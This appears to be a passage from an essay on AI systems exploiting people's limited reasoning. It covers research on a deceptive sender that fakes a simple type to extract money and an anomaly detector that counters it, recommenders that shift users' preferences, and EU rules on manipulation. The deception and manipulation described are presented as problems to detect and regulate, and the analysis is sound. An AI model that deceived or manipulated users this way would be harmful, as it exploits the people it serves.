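In a level-k model, a player can only picture people who reason less deeply than they do, so a level-1 player takes a level-2 player for level 0. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the level-1 player never considers the right explanation. To consider it, they would need a model of someone who is modeling them, and that model would have to contain their own reasoning, including the model itself.

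*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates what a deeper player can do with this advantage. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers a share of it to a receiver. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses.

The receiver believes that every sender is one of three simple types. One type offers a random share of the money, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other two are greedy. They start near zero and raise an offer only after a refusal, and one insists on keeping at least 10% of the money while the other insists on at least 50%. The receiver should refuse a greedy sender until the offers stop rising, but should accept any offer from a random sender because refusing achieves nothing.

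A sender that reasons more deeply can work this out. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a greedy sender would almost never make, so the receiver decides that the sender is random. It then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often, so it is as likely to offer 50%, 10%, 10% and 10% as any other sequence of four, and so the receiver keeps accepting. The sender ends up with 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to keep.

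Alon and colleagues' remedy works even if the receiver doesn't understand the trick. The receiver uses two tests to compare the sender with each type it knows. The first uses a file-compression program to check whether the pattern of offers looks typical of that type, since repeated low offers compress more than random ones. The second checks whether the receiver's total earnings are in the range that the type would produce. If no type passes both tests, the receiver concludes that it is facing something it can't model and refuses every offer for the rest of the game.

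Refusing costs the receiver money too, but the threat of refusal leads the deeper sender to make better and more varied offers. This sender can simulate the receiver, so it can predict when the refusals would start and uses these offers to delay them. With the settings that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

A fairer split didn't always increase the receiver's earnings. With the less greedy of two deeper senders, the receiver earned about the same under some settings and less than half as much under others. The greedier sender made deals with the receiver only when the tests were lenient.

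Strict tests also produce false alarms. A sender that really makes random offers will sometimes look suspicious by chance, and it can't respond to the threat by improving its offers. Those offers average half a unit, so a receiver that wrongly gives up after round four loses about four units over the remaining eight rounds. No setting worked best against every sender. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive detector to paranoia and suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of suspicion.

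All the players were simulated, so the results don't show that people can protect themselves this way. It would also be harder for someone buying a phone plan than for a player in the 12-round game, because a single purchase gives the customer no pattern to examine. With both plans on the list and a precision of 0.5, 27% of customers lose 2 points and the rest lose nothing. A consumer group that pooled thousands of purchases could spot this pattern much more easily.

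The threat to leave also has to be believable. If customers leave with probability d whenever plan B is listed, listing it earns the system an average of 2.34 × (1 − d) points. That is less than the 1 point it earns from listing only plan A if d is above 57%. But few customers with no other seller would give up an average of 9.46 points to punish the system for a loss of 0.54. If a rival sells plan A alone, customers lose nothing by leaving.

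### When people know they are facing a machine

People also change how they play when they know their opponent is an AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a guessing game in which the guess closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Guesses averaged 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by 7 points.

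Much of the change came from students who guessed 0, the Nash equilibrium, which three did against people and 11 did against the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes classified 12 of the 72 students as strong strategic reasoners, mainly because they had found the best strategy in a two-player version of the game. Four of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models were in this group. The evidence about who changed most is thin, because the paper's direct comparison of strong reasoners with everyone else falls just short of conventional statistical significance and counts 17 strong reasoners instead of 12.

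Six of the 11 explained their choice by saying that the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, and one expected them at least to cooperate with each other. Players don't have to choose 0 to share the prize, since it is split equally whenever all three choose the same number.

Both beliefs were wrong about these models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which each guessed 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students' chances of winning, because any guess below 50 wins against two guesses of 50. In the trust game, a player who expected cooperation from a program that only maximized its own profit would have lost money.

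The order of play weakens the result, because every student faced people first and could have learned from the earlier games. Without the one session that opened with the relevant game against people, the average difference shrinks to about 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises from 6% to 17%, but this increase also falls just short of significance.

If the shift is real, a model of human behavior fitted to games between people will mispredict people who know they are facing an AI. In this experiment, such a model would have predicted that 4% of students would guess 0, but 15% did. The steering programs described earlier learned from records of people who had no reason to suspect that a program was trying to influence them, so they might work less well on people who know that one is.

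That would be weak protection. A company whose customers already talk to its chatbot has records of how people behave toward an AI, and can refit its model to those records. The protection may also mostly benefit people who already reason well. And what people expect of language models will probably keep changing as they gain experience, so both the system and its users will rely on beliefs that go out of date.

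### Limiting how far a system may go

Designers can build limits into the system. Poker researchers already do this when they cap a program's exploitability, the amount it could lose to a perfect opponent. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) extends the idea to games in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. The player assumes that an opponent will do as much damage as possible with probability ε and will otherwise play a best response.

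Take two drivers heading for a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if both go straight, they lose 10 points each. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability q. Then

going straight pays (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q,

swerving pays −q.

Swerving is better if q, the probability that the other driver goes straight, is above 10%. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomize, each goes straight 10% of the time. A driver who sets ε above 10% should therefore always swerve.

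The method needs a sensible value for ε, and Ganzfried suggests basing it on what the player knows about the opponent and how bad a mistake would be. But the method protects only the person who uses it. A seller using it would protect its own income against unpredictable customers.

A limit meant to protect customers has to cap their losses. Suppose a phone company's system may list plan B only if the average customer loses no more than 0.1 points as a result. Each customer who picks B by mistake loses 2 points, so the average loss is 2 × P(B), and at most 5% of customers may pick B. That requires customers' choices to have a precision of about 1.5 or higher. A system that estimates the precision at 2 calculates an average loss of 0.04 and lists B. If the true precision is 0.5, the average loss is 0.54, more than five times the limit.

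Leaving B off would avoid this risk, but people with a good reason to want B couldn't choose it. To set the limit well, a designer needs to know how often people make mistakes and what they want.

### Penalizing changes in what people want

A system can also change its users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them. A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement therefore has an incentive to push users toward those tastes. Ordinary measures of engagement can't reveal this shift, because a user whose preferences the system has completely changed may be very engaged.

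The method trains a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network learns to estimate each user's current preferences and predict how those preferences will change. Designers can then simulate how a new recommender would affect users before releasing it.

Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they consider fairly safe, rather than defining bad changes directly. The first is the preferences users started with, and the second is the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random content. They call the changes that random content would produce "natural". Their method then rewards the recommender for content that users would value under both of these sets of preferences as well as their current ones.

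Suppose a user's taste for angry political clips has grown after months of watching them. A clip scores 2 points by the user's current preferences, −1 by their original preferences and 0 by their natural ones. A news report scores 1 by all three. A recommender that counts only current preferences shows the clip, but one that weights all three equally shows the report, because the report's total is 3 and the clip's is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

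Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table shows how valuable the recommended content was by each standard, for recommenders trained directly on those users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for engagement now | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Aims for long-run engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

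Without the penalty, the long-run recommender moved nearly everyone to the same narrow set of preferences, and they ended up watching content that had negative value by their original standards. Aiming only for immediate engagement reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The penalty worked about as well when the recommender was trained only on a learned model of the users, as a company would have to do in practice.

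The recommender with the penalty was bound to do better on the two added standards, since it was trained on them. The moderate loss in engagement, about 30%, is more informative. A company that depends on advertising might still find that loss too large.

To use the method, a designer must assume some rule for how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues used a version of the logit formula, and their estimates remained fairly accurate when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that real preferences may change in more complicated ways than the simulated ones.

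The reference points have problems too. If a student discovers a love of chemistry through a video app, the method may count that change against the app. And because a random feed can also change people, comparing against one doesn't show what they would be like with no feed.

A bigger gap is that the penalty applies only to changes. The man who watches videos past midnight because he has poor self-control may have had that weakness for years. The penalty would not apply to a feed that exploits it without making it worse.

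### Learning from later regret

Training could instead reward a system for what people think of its advice later. In Anthropic's study of Claude, users seemed to rate the assistant lower for harm only after they noticed it, so feedback given after the harm is more informative than a thumbs-up given before it.

Regret can only correct a system if people notice what went wrong. Suppose a fraction d of the customers who pick plan B by mistake later realize it and switch to plan A. Each mistaken sale then earns the system 6(1 − d) + d points on average. That is more than the 1 point from plan A unless every customer notices, so letting people switch isn't enough to discourage the system from listing B. If training also subtracts R points for each regretted sale, mistaken sales stop paying only when

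R > 5(1 − d) / d.

If half of these customers notice, a penalty of 5 points is enough. If only one in ten notices, the penalty must be 45 points. Designers would therefore have to estimate how many customers never notice, and those customers are inherently hard to count.

Regret can also mislead in the other direction. Someone may regret a sound investment because the market fell, or an honest conversation because it went poorly. Waiting a month for feedback also gives the system a month to influence it. Carroll and colleagues' long-run recommender shows this danger, because a system that optimizes for users' later satisfaction can increase that satisfaction by serving them well or by changing what satisfies them. A company would do better to have someone other than the assistant collect the feedback, and to check some of it against facts such as bills and refunds.

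### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

All of these limits depend on a company choosing to adopt them, but Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has been legally binding since February 2, 2025. Two of its prohibitions concern manipulation and exploitation.

Point (a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, and doesn't require proof of impaired decision-making. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

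The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The Commission says in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

The Commission reads point (a) as applying even when nobody intends the manipulation. It can cover a chatbot that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because human feedback rewarded them. That would include an assistant like the one Williams and colleagues trained in simulation, if someone released it to the public. Point (a) may not apply if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

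Authorities would normally ask how a technique affects an average member of the group it targets. This test could miss a system that treats 98% of people well and misleads the other 2%. The Commission says authorities may look at specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized.

The rule covers only significant harm, which excludes much of what experiments have measured. The Commission lists as factors how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But it also says the effect on each individual must be significant. A phone company that made a million customers lose an average of 0.54 points each would do a lot of damage in total but probably wouldn't break this rule.

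The ban could cover some companion apps and not others. The Commission gives the example of an app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behavior, which could meet the threshold of significant harm. An app that is merely engaging, and isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, is not banned. Delaying a goodbye by a minute, as some apps did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, would hardly count as significant harm by itself, although the cumulative effect of doing it every night might.

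Lawmakers approved changes to the Act in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes them as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that Article 5 gained two more bans on December 2, one on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Neither ban concerns the exploitation of people's errors in reasoning.

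### Consumer law and company thresholds

European consumer law sets a lower bar. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't have taken. Authorities don't have to prove that anyone's behavior changed, and the harm doesn't have to be significant. A business can break the rule even with accurate information if it presents that information misleadingly.

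Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using dark patterns, which are interfaces that mislead or pressure users into doing things they may not intend. The table compares the four rules as the Commission described them in 2025.

| Rule | What it targets | Effect required |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Impaired decision and significant harm |
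| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Distorted behavior and significant harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading or aggressive business practices | Likely to change an average consumer's decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Dark patterns on online platforms | Users misled or pressured into unintended actions |

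The consumer rules could well apply to the tedious form that made plan A less attractive, because the form's only purpose is to make people choose worse. Listing plan B next to plan A, with honest prices, would be much harder to challenge. The listing exploits people in the sense used here, but it shows customers everything they need to make the right choice.

AI companies have also written rules for themselves, aimed at much larger dangers. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Its threshold for manipulation covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks and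 left it mainly to its usage policies and its rules for model behavior.

Such thresholds depend on what a model can do, but exploiting predictable errors often takes very little capability, as with the phone plans and the companion apps' goodbyes. A company could therefore stay far below any threshold for dangerous manipulation while its product steadily takes advantage of users.

### Is ordinary bounded reasoning a protected vulnerability?

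Point (b) of Article 5 almost certainly doesn't protect people just because a system predicts them better than they predict it. The list of protected conditions is closed, and the Commission leaves out loneliness because anyone can experience it. The same reasoning excludes thinking only two steps ahead or forgetting to cancel a subscription. A system that picked out customers who stop comparing prices after the second shop would fall under point (b) only if it exploited something on the list, such as reduced cognitive capacity in old age.

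Point (a) offers more protection because it applies to the technique, regardless of who the person is. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit "cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors". Its examples of subliminal techniques include drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another, and altering their sense of time. A video app that deliberately made users lose track of the time would fit that description. For the man who thinks it is half past eleven when it is half past twelve, it would still be unclear whether a year of lost sleep amounts to significant harm.

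In consumer law, people's protection depends on how rational the average consumer is assumed to be. Courts treat this person as reasonably well informed, observant and careful, which sounds a lot like the perfectly rational agent of traditional economics. But in *Compass Banca* (November 2024), the Court of Justice held that this definition doesn't rule out that cognitive biases may impair a person's decisions. The Commission has also advised courts and authorities to use behavioral evidence when judging how consumers are likely to react.

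Research on limited reasoning could help customers in court, because a company that trains a model to predict its customers' mistakes creates a record of what it expected them to do. If the forecast showed that 27% of customers would pick the worse plan, and that a longer form would raise this to 38%, the company would struggle to argue that the form was harmless.
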